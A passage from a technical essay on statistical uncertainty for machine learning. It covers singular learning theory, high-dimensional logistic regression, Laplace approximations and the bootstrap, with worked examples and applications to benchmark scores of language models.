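The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory for models of this kind. *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) defines a model as regular if different parameters always give different probability distributions and its Fisher matrix is always positive definite. All other models, including neural networks, are singular. The theory is Bayesian, so it starts with a prior distribution over the parameters and uses the data to update it to a posterior distribution. As the amount of data grows, the posterior approaches a normal distribution if the model is regular, but not if it is singular.

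In the product model, if the true slope is 0, the posterior is proportional to exp(−na²b²/2) times the prior, apart from random variation. It has a cross-shaped ridge along the two axes, where one parameter is 0 and the other can be anything. As *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) explains, a suitable change of coordinates turns the posterior of any singular model, for large n, into a mixture of "standard forms", each containing the exponential of −n times a product of even powers, such as a²b². Finding those coordinates for a network with millions of parameters is a hard problem in algebraic geometry, as *Dead Directions* (2026) points out.

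Watanabe's theory summarises the geometry in one number, the learning coefficient λ. The volume of parameter settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. In a regular model with two parameters, these settings fill an ellipse whose area is proportional to ε, so λ = 1. In the product model with a slope of 6, they fill a strip of width proportional to √ε around the curve ab = 6, so λ = 1/2, as in a regular model with one parameter. Twice λ is therefore an effective number of parameters, though it need not be a whole number.

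*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) explains that if the model can represent the truth, λ is at most p/2, and for large n the average error of Bayesian predictions is about λ/n. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average loss in log-probability compared with the true distribution. A network with a million parameters can therefore predict as well as a much smaller regular model. This supports the reply about predictions, but only for Bayesian ones, which average over the whole posterior. In a singular model, a single best fit generally has a larger error than the Bayesian prediction, whereas in a regular model the two errors are equal to leading order.

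The result λ/n is also an average over inputs and data sets, so it does not give an interval for an individual prediction. *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022) lists the theory's main practical products as methods for model comparison and formulas that relate expected loss to cross-validation.

Estimating λ is difficult too. For three-layer networks, *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives only upper bounds at the singular points. Researchers have used random sampling to estimate a local version of λ for language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and for a 9-billion-parameter reward model. But *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) notes that they had no reference for how far to let the samples move from the trained parameters.

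### Many parameters, all of them identified

The normal limit can fail even if every parameter is identified and the Fisher matrix has an inverse. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of its inputs, with the coefficients as weights, and converts it into the probability of a yes. By a common rule of thumb, five or ten observations per coefficient are enough. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested this rule on simulated data with 4,000 observations and 800 coefficients, half of which had a true value of 0.

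For these zero coefficients, the classical formula gives a standard deviation of 2.66, but the actual standard deviation over 10,000 simulated data sets was about 4.75. A 95% interval based on the classical value would contain the true value only 73% of the time. For one typical zero coefficient, the standard errors that software calculated from each data set were all below 4.5. Likelihood-ratio tests at the 5% level rejected a true hypothesis 10.8% of the time. Estimates of nonzero coefficients were also biased, averaging about 1.5 times the true value.

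The classical proof replaces the log-likelihood with a quadratic around the true coefficients, which works only if the fitted scores are close to the true ones. Each coefficient's error changes a score only slightly, but 800 such errors add up. Sur and Candès's formulas imply that a new observation's fitted score is 1.5 times its true score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2.1. Doubling both the number of observations and the number of coefficients, with the same overall signal strength, does not reduce this error. Linear regression with normal noise does not have this problem, because its log-likelihood is exactly quadratic.

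The problems with the coefficients also affect predictions. An observation with a true score of 2 has a probability of 0.88, but its fitted score averages 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. The classical formula gives the score a standard uncertainty of about 1.2, when the correct value is about 2.1. Because of this underestimate and the bias, the 95% interval contains the true score only about 68% of the time.

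More data per coefficient reduces the problem slowly. With ten observations per coefficient, the estimates are still 17% too large on average. Sur and Candès cite an earlier result that the normal approximation holds for a broad family of models if p²/n approaches 0. With 800 coefficients, that would require many more than 640,000 observations. Their own results show that, for independent, normally distributed inputs, the classical standard deviation becomes accurate under the weaker condition that p/n approaches 0.

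With too few observations, a model may have no finite best estimate to put an error bar on. If p is more than half of n, the inputs almost always separate the yes and no cases perfectly, and the fit then keeps improving as the coefficients grow without limit. A strong signal causes this at even smaller values of p/n.

Sur and Candès also derived a correction that gave the 5% test an actual rejection rate of 5.01% in a simulation with ten observations per coefficient. Its only unknown is the overall strength of the signal, which they propose to estimate from the subsample size at which the model can no longer be fitted. But their theory covers logistic regression with independent inputs, whereas a neural network has a different form and the features in its hidden layers are not independent.

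### The Laplace approximation

The most common way to adapt the classical theorem to neural networks is the Laplace approximation, which places a normal distribution around the trained parameters. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026), the covariance is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss including weight decay. Weight decay corresponds to a normal prior with standard deviation τ, which adds 1/τ² to every diagonal entry of the Hessian.

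This addition usually makes the matrix invertible, so the method gives an answer even when the Fisher matrix is singular. But in directions the data don't determine, the uncertainty comes from τ, a setting engineers typically choose to improve accuracy.

The simplest way to use the approximation is to draw parameters from it and run the network with each draw, but the results are often poor. In the product model with a slope of 6, weight decay favours a = b ≈ 2.45. The undetermined direction at that point raises one parameter and lowers the other by the same amount. The normal distribution extends along this straight line, but the true solutions follow a curve. Changing each parameter by 2.45 along the line gives a slope of 4.9 × 0 = 0. If the draws have a standard deviation of 2 along the line, their average slope is 4 instead of 6.

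*Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be* (2026) describes severe underfitting as a known fault of the Laplace approximation. *Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) sets out the remedy, which is to linearise the network at the trained parameters and apply the first-order formula. Along the straight line in the example, the predicted slope now stays at 6, but the formula is still unreliable where there is curvature or a kink. The results also depend on how the engineer parameterises the network.

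### What the shortcuts discard

The covariance matrix for a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries. At four bytes each, they take up 4 million terabytes, or half that if the computer stores each symmetric pair once. Inverting even a small network's matrix takes a lot of computation. *Bayesian polynomial neural networks and polynomial neural ordinary differential equations* (2023) reports a limit of about 50,000 parameters for the pseudo-inverse, based on experience.

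Practical versions therefore keep only part of the matrix. The table gives the approximate number of entries for a network with about a billion weights, arranged in 60 layers of 4,096 × 4,096.

| Version | Entries | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 10¹⁸ | Nothing |
| One block per layer | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | Correlations between layers |
| Kronecker blocks | 2 billion | The same, plus detail within each layer |
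| Diagonal | 1 billion | All correlations |
| Last layer only | 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | Uncertainty in the other 59 layers |
| Last layer, Kronecker | 34 million | The same, plus detail within the last layer |

A Kronecker block approximates a layer's matrix by combining two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. Even the last layer of this network needs the approximation, because its full covariance matrix would take more than 1,000 terabytes to store.

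Discarding correlations can make an interval either too wide or too narrow. In the earlier straight-line model of flat prices, the errors in the two parameters had a correlation of −0.98. The diagonal method drops the matrix's off-diagonal entries before inverting it. For a flat of 80 m², close to the middle of the data, it gives a standard uncertainty of 5,600 euros instead of 4,000. For a flat of 200 m², it gives 10,700 euros instead of 30,700, so its 95% interval contains the true average price only about half the time.

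Using a separate block for each layer causes a similar error because it ignores correlations between layers. The product model is a network with two layers of one weight each, and ignoring the correlation between the two weights doubles the variance of the prediction. In a chain of ten such layers, the variance would be ten times too large.

The last-layer version treats all earlier layers as exactly known. For the product model this happens to give the right interval, because the last weight can produce any slope on its own. In general, with the same noise and prior, fixing some of a linearised model's parameters can narrow its intervals but never widen them. The same holds for subnetwork versions, which keep the covariance of a selected group of parameters. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) includes, for comparison, a selection rule that takes the last k parameters.

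### Measured quality

Murfet and colleagues tested the Laplace approximation on small networks with three inputs and three outputs. They kept the early layers fixed and applied the approximation to the last one or two, which had at most 18 parameters. Its prediction error was at least ten times that of the alternatives, which included sampling from the posterior. They had expected trouble with two layers, where the model is singular, but had thought the method was sound for the last layer alone.

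According to *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026), a systematic comparison by Daxberger and colleagues in 2021 found that diagonal and last-layer approximations often predicted at least as well as more faithful ones. The 2026 paper takes this as a sign that the exact structure of the covariance matters little.

That conclusion does not extend to intervals. A method can have good predictive performance with intervals of the wrong width, because predictive performance depends largely on how good the central predictions are. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (2025) directly measured the coverage of intervals meant to contain future outcomes. The linearised Laplace intervals contained too few of them, and restricting the method to the last layer made the shortfall much worse.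 Yet a 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describes last-layer methods as the most practical form of the Laplace approximation, so they are the versions people are most likely to use.

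## How the bootstrap works and what it assumes

The bootstrap treats the data as if they were the whole population and repeats the analysis on new data sets drawn from them, so it needs no derivatives or Fisher matrix. Efron (1979), in *Bootstrap Methods*, proposed it as a method related to the jackknife but more widely applicable and more dependable. Efron and Gong (1983) described the general theme as "the substitution of raw computing power for theoretical analysis". They added that a good parametric analysis can be far more efficient when its assumptions hold, but that those assumptions are often hard to justify.

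### The algorithm

For n observations, the procedure is:

1. Draw n observations at random from the data, putting each one back before drawing the next. The result is a resample.
2. Repeat the whole analysis on the resample. For a trained model, this means training it again.
3. Record the quantity of interest, such as a mean, a coefficient or a prediction.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until there are B results.
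5. Take the standard deviation of the B results as the standard uncertainty.

Suppose a sample consists of the numbers 2, 4, 4, 7 and 13, whose mean is 6. One resample might be 13, 4, 2, 13, 4, with a mean of 7.2, and another 4, 4, 7, 2, 4, with a mean of 4.2. The analyst wants to know how far a sample mean tends to fall from the population mean, which is unknown. For the resamples, the original five numbers are the population, so the bootstrap uses the distances between the resample means and 6 in place of the unknown distances.

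Five numbers have 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely resamples, few enough for a computer to list. Twenty numbers have about 10²⁶, so in practice the computer draws some at random. For a mean, a formula gives the standard deviation that endless resampling would approach. The average squared deviation of the five numbers from their mean, 6, is 14.8, so the standard deviation of the resample means is √(14.8/5) = 1.72.

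The textbook formula gives a standard error of 1.92. It divides the sum of the squared deviations, 74, by n − 1 = 4 instead of 5, because the values in a sample lie closer to their own mean than to the population mean. The bootstrap divides by 5 because it treats the sample as the population, whose mean is exactly 6. Its standard error for a mean is therefore √((n − 1)/n) times the textbook value, making it 11% too small for 5 observations and 1% too small for 50. Drawing only four numbers in each resample removes the difference, because √(14.8/4) = 1.92.

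For a mean, the bootstrap only reproduces a formula, so it is more useful when no formula exists. Efron's paper already applied it to a trained model, a linear classifier. A classifier's error rate on its own training data tends to understate its true error rate, and Efron estimated the size of this gap by refitting the classifier to each resample. In both of the paper's examples, the bootstrap did better than leaving out one observation at a time.

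A resample usually repeats some observations and omits others. The chance that it omits a particular one is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as n grows. A large resample therefore contains about 63% of the original observations, so a model trained on it has less to learn from than the original model.

### Other ways to make new data sets

The pairs bootstrap resamples whole examples. In a model of flat prices, each sale drawn keeps its own floor area and price. The method therefore allows the noise to be larger for some flats than for others, but a resample can leave out a rare kind of flat altogether.

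The residual bootstrap keeps every original floor area. The analyst fits the model once, calculates the residuals (actual prices minus fitted prices), adds a randomly drawn residual to each fitted price and refits the model to these artificial prices. The method assumes the model has the right form and the noise is equally large everywhere. It also assumes the residuals are about as large as the real noise, which is false for a model with nearly as many parameters as observations. A variant called the wild bootstrap allows unequal noise by keeping each residual with its own flat and multiplying it by a random number, such as 1 or −1.

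The parametric bootstrap draws new data from a fitted probability distribution, such as a normal curve. This works well if the distribution is right. The Bayesian bootstrap gives each observation a random positive weight instead of redrawing the data. Every observation therefore stays in the fit, but the fitting procedure has to accept weights.

Subsampling draws m observations without replacement, where m is smaller than n. Estimates from smaller samples vary more, so the analyst has to scale the spread down, by a factor of √(m/n) for a mean.

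If θ₍ᵢ₎ is the result without observation i, the jackknife standard error is

√( (n − 1)/n × Σ(θ₍ᵢ₎ − average)² )

For the five numbers, the leave-one-out means are 7, 6.5, 6.5, 5.75 and 4.25, and the formula gives exactly the textbook value.

| Method | What changes in each new data set | Standard error of the mean of 2, 4, 4, 7, 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs bootstrap | Which examples appear, and how often | 1.72 |
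| Residual bootstrap | Which residual goes with which input | 1.72 |
| Parametric bootstrap (normal, standard deviation 4.30) | All outcomes | 1.92 |
| Bayesian bootstrap | The weights of the examples | 1.57 |
| Subsampling, m = 2 | Which two examples appear | 1.49 |
| Jackknife | Which example is missing | 1.92 |

The differences come mostly from the small sample. Subsampling gives a low value because each subsample of two observations contains 40% of the data, and dividing by √(1 − 0.4) brings it back to 1.92. With 1,000 observations and subsamples of 30, all six methods would agree to within about 2%.

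The jackknife can fail even in large samples. Efron showed that it is a linear approximation to the bootstrap, in effect a delta method, so it is unreliable for results, such as the median, that do not change smoothly with the data. Leaving out one of the five numbers gives a median of either 4 or 5.5, and two values provide little information about the median's full range. For large samples, the jackknife variance of a median equals the correct variance multiplied by a random factor with a mean of 2 and a variance of 20, and collecting more data does not reduce this error.

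The bootstrap variance of a median approaches the correct value as the sample grows. Efron tested the method on 200 simulated samples of 13 normally distributed numbers. The median's true average error was 0.95 on the scale he used, and the bootstrap estimates averaged 1.01, with a standard deviation of 0.31. The estimates were close on average, but one from a single small sample could easily be off by a third.

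### From resamples to a confidence interval

The simplest bootstrap interval, the percentile interval, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap results. For the mean of the five numbers, it is 3.2 to 9.6. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, calls the percentile interval quick and dirty and warns that it is too short in small samples. In Hesterberg's example, a student recorded the minutes of commercials in ten half-hours of television. The percentile interval for the average was 8.38 to 9.99, while the classical t interval, which allows for the small sample, was wider, at 8.21 to 10.20.

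With normally distributed data, a 95% percentile interval for a mean covers the true mean about 90% of the time for samples of 10 and 85% for samples of 5. Coverage falls short because the bootstrap standard error is slightly too small and the method doesn't account for the uncertainty in that standard error. Hesterberg's expanded percentile interval compensates by using more extreme percentiles, such as the 0.1st and 99.9th for five observations.

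The reverse percentile interval reflects the percentile interval around the estimate. It assumes that if resample results tend to overshoot the estimate, the estimate probably overshoots the truth. If q is a percentile of the bootstrap results, the corresponding limit is twice the estimate minus q. The limits can be impossible values. If a model answers 49 of 50 questions correctly, the percentile interval is 94% to 100%, but the reverse percentile interval extends to 102%.

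The bias-corrected and accelerated interval (BCa) keeps the bootstrap results and changes which percentiles mark its ends. Instead of 2.5% and 97.5%, it uses

Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. The number z₀ measures how far the middle of the bootstrap results lies from the estimate. The number a measures how quickly the standard error changes with the true value, and the analyst usually calculates it with a jackknife. If both are 0, the result is the ordinary percentile interval. For the five numbers, z₀ is 0.09 and a is 0.07, so the interval uses the 5.9th and 99.3rd percentiles.

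The studentised interval, or bootstrap t, resamples a ratio. For each resample, the analyst divides the difference between the resample's result and the original estimate by the resample's own standard error. The percentiles of this ratio replace the usual ±1.96:

lower limit = estimate − (97.5th percentile) × standard error

upper limit = estimate − (2.5th percentile) × standard error

For the five numbers, these percentiles are 2.1 and −6.5. The ratio varies much more on the negative side because a resample without the 13 has both a low mean and a small standard error.

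| 95% interval for the mean | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 3.2 | 9.6 |
| Reverse percentile | 2.4 | 8.8 |
| BCa | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Expanded percentile | 2.4 | 11.8 |
| Studentised | 1.9 | 18.6 |
| Classical t | 0.7 | 11.3 |

When a population has a few large values, as these data suggest, a typical small sample misses them and underestimates the mean. A good interval should therefore reach further above the estimate than below it. The studentised interval does this most strongly and the BCa interval does it moderately, but the reverse percentile interval reaches further below the estimate. The classical t interval is always symmetric. Hesterberg argues that the usual minimum of 30 observations should be closer to 5,000 for skewed populations.

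In theory, the coverage error at each end shrinks in proportion to 1/n for the BCa and studentised intervals, but only in proportion to 1/√n for the others. Neither the BCa nor the studentised interval is a safe default for five observations. In 35 of the 3,125 resamples, all five values are equal, so the standard error is 0 and the ratio is infinite. The upper limit of 18.6 depends on these resamples and a few others that are almost constant.

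Studentised intervals can also require a lot of computation, because every resample needs its own standard error. If no formula exists for that standard error, the analyst has to run a second bootstrap inside the first. With 1,000 resamples and 50 inner resamples for each, the inner bootstraps add about 50,000 model fits.

### How many resamples, and at what cost

If the bootstrap results are roughly normal, their standard deviation has a relative random error of about 1/√(2B), where B is the number of resamples. This is 10% for 50 resamples, 5% for 200 and 0.7% for 10,000.

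The ends of a confidence interval need more resamples than a standard error does, because they depend on the rare results in the tails. With 200 resamples, only five results lie below the 2.5th percentile, and the random error of that percentile is about 0.19 standard errors, compared with 0.03 for 10,000 resamples. An analyst can get equally precise ends with about a quarter as many resamples by taking the estimate plus or minus 1.96 bootstrap standard errors, but must then assume that the estimate is normally distributed.

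More resamples cannot make up for too few observations. With 50 normally distributed observations, the estimated standard error is uncertain by about 10% even with unlimited resamples, because the sample itself is random. With 200 resamples, the uncertainty is about 11%, so there is little reason to use many more for a standard error.

Each resample requires fitting the model again, which can be a burden even when the model is small. *Streaming Model Cascades for Semantic SQL* (Liskowski and Schmaus, 2026) studies databases that use a language model to answer a yes-or-no question about every row, such as whether a review is positive. A lightweight model scores all the rows, and a larger one handles only the doubtful ones. To decide which rows are doubtful, the system fits a smooth curve that converts the lightweight model's score into a probability, and it needs an estimate of the curve's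 uncertainty at each score.

The default method estimates this uncertainty from the fit itself, assuming a normal distribution. The bootstrap alternative fits 100 more curves to resamples, so each update takes 101 fits and each query takes 101 evaluations, instead of one of each. Liskowski and Schmaus recommend the bootstrap when the normal approximation may be poor, such as with very few labelled rows, very unequal classes or a curve with sharp features. However, they used the default in all their experiments, so they do not show how much accuracy the extra computation would add.

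Fitting a curve to 100 resamples takes a second if each fit takes 10 milliseconds, but training a network on 100 resamples takes more than three months on the same hardware if each run takes a day. Some newer methods are therefore designed to need only a few training runs.

### Smooth results and independent units

The bootstrap assumes that replacing the population with the sample changes the behaviour of the result only slightly. This assumption fails for a sample maximum. Suppose 1,000 numbers come from a uniform distribution between 0 and an unknown upper limit, and the largest of them is the estimate of that limit. The estimate is always too low, so its error is never exactly 0. But about 63% of resamples include the largest number and therefore have the same maximum as the original sample, so the bootstrap gives a probability of about 63% to an error of exactly 0.

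A resample cannot contain a value above the original sample's maximum, so the percentile interval always lies below the true limit and its coverage is 0%. The reverse percentile interval extends above the maximum, but its coverage is still only about 88%, and collecting more data does not change either figure.

Smaller resamples solve the problem. A subsample of 30 from the 1,000 numbers has only a 3% chance of including the largest, so its maximum nearly always falls below the original maximum, just as the original maximum falls below the true limit. The analyst then has to scale the errors down to the full sample size. The error of the maximum is proportional to 1/n, so the scaling factor is 30/1,000, or 0.03. If the true limit is 1, the subsample maximum is on average about 0.031 below the original maximum. Multiplying by 0.03 gives 0.0009, close to the true average error of 0.0010.

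This remedy requires the analyst to know how fast the error shrinks as the sample grows. The usual factor for a mean, √(30/1,000), would have given 0.0054, which is more than five times too large. The subsample should also be large, but small compared with n. The same remedy works for the mean of a population with infinite variance, where a few huge values dominate and the ordinary bootstrap fails.

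The bootstrap also assumes that the observations are independent. Redrawing them one at a time destroys any dependence between them, so the resamples vary less, or occasionally more, than real new samples would. The analyst can instead redraw blocks of consecutive observations for a time series, or whole groups for grouped data. In both cases, the analyst redraws the largest unit within which observations depend on each other.

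### Benchmark scores

The most common use of the bootstrap in AI evaluation keeps the model fixed and resamples the questions. This requires no retraining, so 10,000 resamples take a few seconds. If each answer counts as 1 or 0, the variance of the score is p(1 − p)/n, as in Efron's simplest example, where p is the share of correct answers and n is the number of questions. For a score of 70% on 400 questions, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3/400), or 2.3 points, and the 95% interval is plus or minus 4.5 points.

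In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) used percentile intervals from 10,000 resamples to test a low-compute way of adjusting a language model. The unadjusted model scored 30.3% plus or minus 1.3 points on 5,000 mathematics problems, and 22.2% plus or minus 13.3 points on 45 science questions. They point out that adding resamples makes the simulation more precise but doesn't add any data to the 45 questions.

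Their adjustment raised the mathematics score by 2.8 points, more than one would expect from chance given the intervals. They also call its gain on the science questions, from 22.2% to 28.9%, one of the clearest. That gain is three more correct answers, while each interval extends six answers in either direction.

When two models answer the same questions, it is better to resample the difference between their results on each question. Hard questions tend to lower both scores, and this shared variation cancels in the difference. Cohen and colleagues did this when comparing answer lengths, but gave a separate interval for each accuracy score.

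The bootstrap understates uncertainty when a model gets a perfect score. If a model answers all 50 questions correctly, every resample also scores 100%, so the interval has no width. Yet a model with a true accuracy of 94% would get a perfect score about 5% of the time. The same problem arises when a safety test finds no harmful answers in 50 attempts. An exact binomial calculation handles both cases without resampling.

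### Questions that come in groups

Benchmark questions often come in groups that share a text, a template or a topic, and a model that gets one question in a group right is more likely to get the others right. If every group has m questions and the correlation between answers in a group is ρ, the variance of the score grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For groups of 8 with a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.1. The standard error of the 70% score then rises from 2.3 to 4.0 points, and the 400 questions provide only as much information as about 129 independent ones. Resampling single questions still gives a standard error of 2.3 points, so the nominal 95% interval covers the true score only about 73% of the time. Resampling the 50 groups gives approximately the right standard error.

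*evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for such analyses, cites *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones. With groups of equal size, a ratio this large requires more than nine answers per group and a high correlation between answers in the same group. It could arise from asking a model the same question ten times and counting the answers as ten separate questions.

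Sometimes the choice of what to resample makes little difference. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, studied language models that answer questions in several steps, for example by looking up documents. They collected 300 runs and measured how well several methods predicted, at checkpoints during each run, whether it would end in a correct answer. Resampling whole runs gave an interval of plus or minus 0.032 for the calibration error, and resampling single checkpoints gave plus or minus 0.027. The runs had only about three checkpoints each. Lin and colleagues still recommend resampling whole runs, because all checkpoints in a run share one outcome and the dependence among them grows with the run's length.

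Resampling groups works only if there are enough of them. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied why language models go through an early phase in which, given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", they rate "John" as a likelier next word than the correct name, "Mary". They replaced the output of selected parts of the network with an average and measured how much this increased the preference for the correct name. Their prompts came from a few sentence templates with different names filled in, so they used a nested bootstrap, which redraws templates and then redraws items within each chosen template.

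Three of their four models had only three template groups, and the other had four. With three groups, 1 in 27 resamples (3.7%) consists of the lowest-scoring group repeated three times, and the same is true of the highest-scoring group. A 95% percentile interval cuts off only 2.5% at each end, so if each group is large, it runs from the lowest group average to the highest. It misses the true average whenever all three group averages fall on the same side of it, which happens in about a quarter of studies, so its coverage is about 75%. With four groups, coverage is about 80%.

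Dahiya and Blondin acknowledge the shortage of templates and report a second interval that resamples items without redrawing templates, but this interval is generally narrower, so it does not solve the problem. All four of their nested intervals for the main effect lie above 0, but one runs from 0.004 to 0.362. With four groups, this is weak evidence that the effect in that model is positive.

### Fitted steps inside the analysis

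Step 2 of the algorithm repeats the whole analysis, including any fitting to the data. Three of the prediction methods that Lin and colleagues compared had to be fitted to the runs, so the researchers refitted all three in every resample. Fitting them once and resampling only their predictions would have left out the variation that comes from fitting and made the intervals too narrow.

The researchers fitted each method on one half of the runs and tested it on the other. If copies of the same run had landed in both halves, the method would have been tested on data used to fit it, so they assigned the original runs to halves and kept all copies of each run together.

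Each resample contains only about 63% of the distinct runs, so a model refitted on it has fewer distinct examples to learn from. One comparison measured how well an agent's stated confidence and a fitted baseline each separate successes from failures. Stated confidence led by 0.029 on the full data and by an average of 0.045 across the resamples. The lead grew because having fewer distinct runs weakens the baseline but not stated confidence, which needs no fitting. The reported interval is for the 0.045 average, not the full-data lead of 0.029. Lin and colleagues add that the procedure may make the intervals slightly too wide.

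### What the interval leaves out

A bootstrap interval doesn't include uncertainty from anything that stays fixed across the resamples. For a benchmark score, that includes the trained model, the wording of the prompt and the program that marks the answers.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured the effect of wording on five small language models. They moved the instruction, such as a request to name the topic of a news item, from beside the text to farther away. On two benchmarks with short texts, accuracy fell for every model, by between 6 and 47 points, with the largest fall from 75% to 28%. With 500 questions, a bootstrap interval around the 75% would be plus or minus 4 points. The same change had no consistent effect on two reasoning benchmarks, so an analyst could not add a standard allowance to every interval.

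The marking program can affect scores even more. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked the models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, their program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the text or of its last line. The average score was 14%, below the 25% expected from guessing. A program that searched the same texts for phrases such as "Final answer" gave 76%.

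## Why the bootstrap misjudges error when parameters rival observations in number

A bootstrap interval can also misestimate the data variability it does include. Resampling works only if the data and the fitted model closely resemble the population, and a model with hundreds of coefficients can fit much of the noise in its data. *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (El Karoui and Purdom, 2016) tests the bootstrap on the simplest such model, a linear regression whose number of coefficients p is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations n.

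They tested 95% intervals for only one coefficient, chosen in advance. For each ratio of coefficients to observations (p/n), they simulated 1,000 data sets of 500 observations, with independent, normally distributed inputs and noise, and computed percentile intervals from 1,000 resamples of each. The share of intervals that miss the true coefficient should be 5%. With 150 coefficients (p/n = 0.3), it was 9.8% for the residual bootstrap and 3.3% for the pairs bootstrap. With 250 coefficients (p/n = 0.5), the rates were 18.8% and 0%, respectively. Real data would usually be harder, because in these simulations the model had the right form and there were no outliers.

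### Residuals that are smaller than the noise

The residual bootstrap keeps the inputs fixed and redraws the residuals as if they were the noise. But least squares minimizes the sum of squared residuals, so part of the noise ends up in the fitted values. The leverage hᵢ of observation i is how far its fitted value moves when its outcome moves by one unit. If the noise has variance σ², its residual has variance σ²(1 − hᵢ).

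The leverages always add up to p, so their average is p/n. With normally distributed inputs and a large sample, every leverage is close to this average, so the residuals have a variance of about σ²(1 − p/n). The same shortfall from σ² made the delta method's intervals too narrow when it estimated the noise from the training error.

The interval is √(1 − p/n) times the correct width. At p/n = 0.3, it extends 1.64 standard errors from the estimate instead of 1.96, which gives an error rate of 10%. At p/n = 0.5, the same calculation gives 17%. The measured rate was 18.8%, and a repeat with a different noise distribution gave 15.5%. Both measurements have a standard uncertainty of about 1.2 percentage points.

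Dividing each residual by √(1 − hᵢ) solves the problem for least squares, but not for regressions that limit the influence of outliers, such as those that minimise absolute errors or the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. For these methods, the uncorrected residual bootstrap had error rates of 9% to 14% at p/n = 0.3 and 20% to 21% at 0.5. The standard rescaling of residuals for the Huber loss didn't help, because it relies on approximations that require p/n to be small.

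El Karoui and Purdom therefore tried leave-one-out errors, the errors in predicting each observation i from a model fitted without it. For least squares, this error equals the residual divided by 1 − hᵢ, so its variance is about σ²/(1 − p/n), which is too large. They rescaled the errors so that their variance matched an estimate of the noise variance (the sum of squared least-squares residuals divided by n − p), then resampled from them. With this method, error rates for absolute-error and Huber regression were between 2.6% and 5.4% for p/n from 0.1 to 0.5.

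Rescaling corrects the variance of these errors but not the shape of their distribution. When p/n is small, the shape is nearly right. El Karoui and Purdom proved that the shape hardly matters when p/n is close to 1, because the uncertainty of the coefficients then depends only on the noise variance. Between these extremes, the evidence comes from simulation.

### The jackknife and the pairs bootstrap

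The jackknife errs in the opposite direction, overestimating the variance. Each least-squares coefficient is a weighted sum of the outcomes, with weights aᵢ that depend on the inputs. The coefficient's true variance is σ² times the sum of the aᵢ². Leaving out observation i changes the coefficient by aᵢ times the leave-one-out error, and the jackknife adds up the squares of these changes. Since the leave-one-out errors have variance σ²/(1 − p/n) rather than σ², the jackknife variance is too large by a factor of 1/(1 − p/n).

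The pairs bootstrap, which resamples whole observations, overstates the variance. With normally distributed inputs of variance 1, the true variance of a coefficient is approximately σ²/(n − p), where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of observations and p is the number of coefficients. The variance therefore depends on the surplus of observations over coefficients. With 500 observations and 250 coefficients, the surplus is 250, but a resample contains only about 316 distinct observations. Its surplus is about 66, so its coefficients are much less stable. If p exceeds about 63% of n, the resample has fewer distinct observations than coefficients, and infinitely many sets of coefficients fit it equally well, even though the original data have a unique solution.

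El Karoui and Purdom derived a formula for the overstatement. Let κ = p/n, and let w be the number of times a resample includes a given observation. For large n, w follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 1. Choose c so that the average of 1/(1 + cw) is 1 − κ, and let S be the average of 1/(1 + cw)². The bootstrap variance divided by the true variance is then

(1 − κ)/(1 − κ − S) − 1/κ

At κ = 0.5, c is 2.82 and S is 0.398, which gives a ratio of 2.9. The proof requires that w is never 0. The bootstrap doesn't meet this condition, but the simulations agree well with the formula, with a median ratio of 1.33 at κ = 0.3 and 2.81 at κ = 0.5.

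The table compares the three methods for least squares with normal inputs. The variance ratios come from the formulas, and the error rates from the simulations.

| p/n | Residual bootstrap: variance ratio | Error rate | Pairs bootstrap: variance ratio | Error rate | Jackknife: variance ratio | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 6.0% | 1.03 | 5.2% | 1.11 | 3.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 9.8% | 1.32 | 3.3% | 1.43 | 2.1% |
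| 0.5 | 0.50 | 18.8% | 2.91 | 0.0% | 2.00 | 0.5% |

Intervals with an error rate near zero can be so wide that they miss real effects. At p/n = 0.5, the pairs bootstrap intervals were 74% wider than correct ones in the tabulated results (80% in the text). If a coefficient is large enough for a correct 95% interval to exclude zero in 80% of studies, an interval 74% wider would exclude zero in only about 27%.

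Resampling estimates variance best for least squares. For absolute-error regression, the pairs bootstrap's variance estimate was already twice the correct value at p/n = 0.3. The jackknife's estimate was also twice as large as it should be, even with 100 observations per coefficient, and was 14 times the correct value with two observations per coefficient.

### Corrections that depend on the inputs

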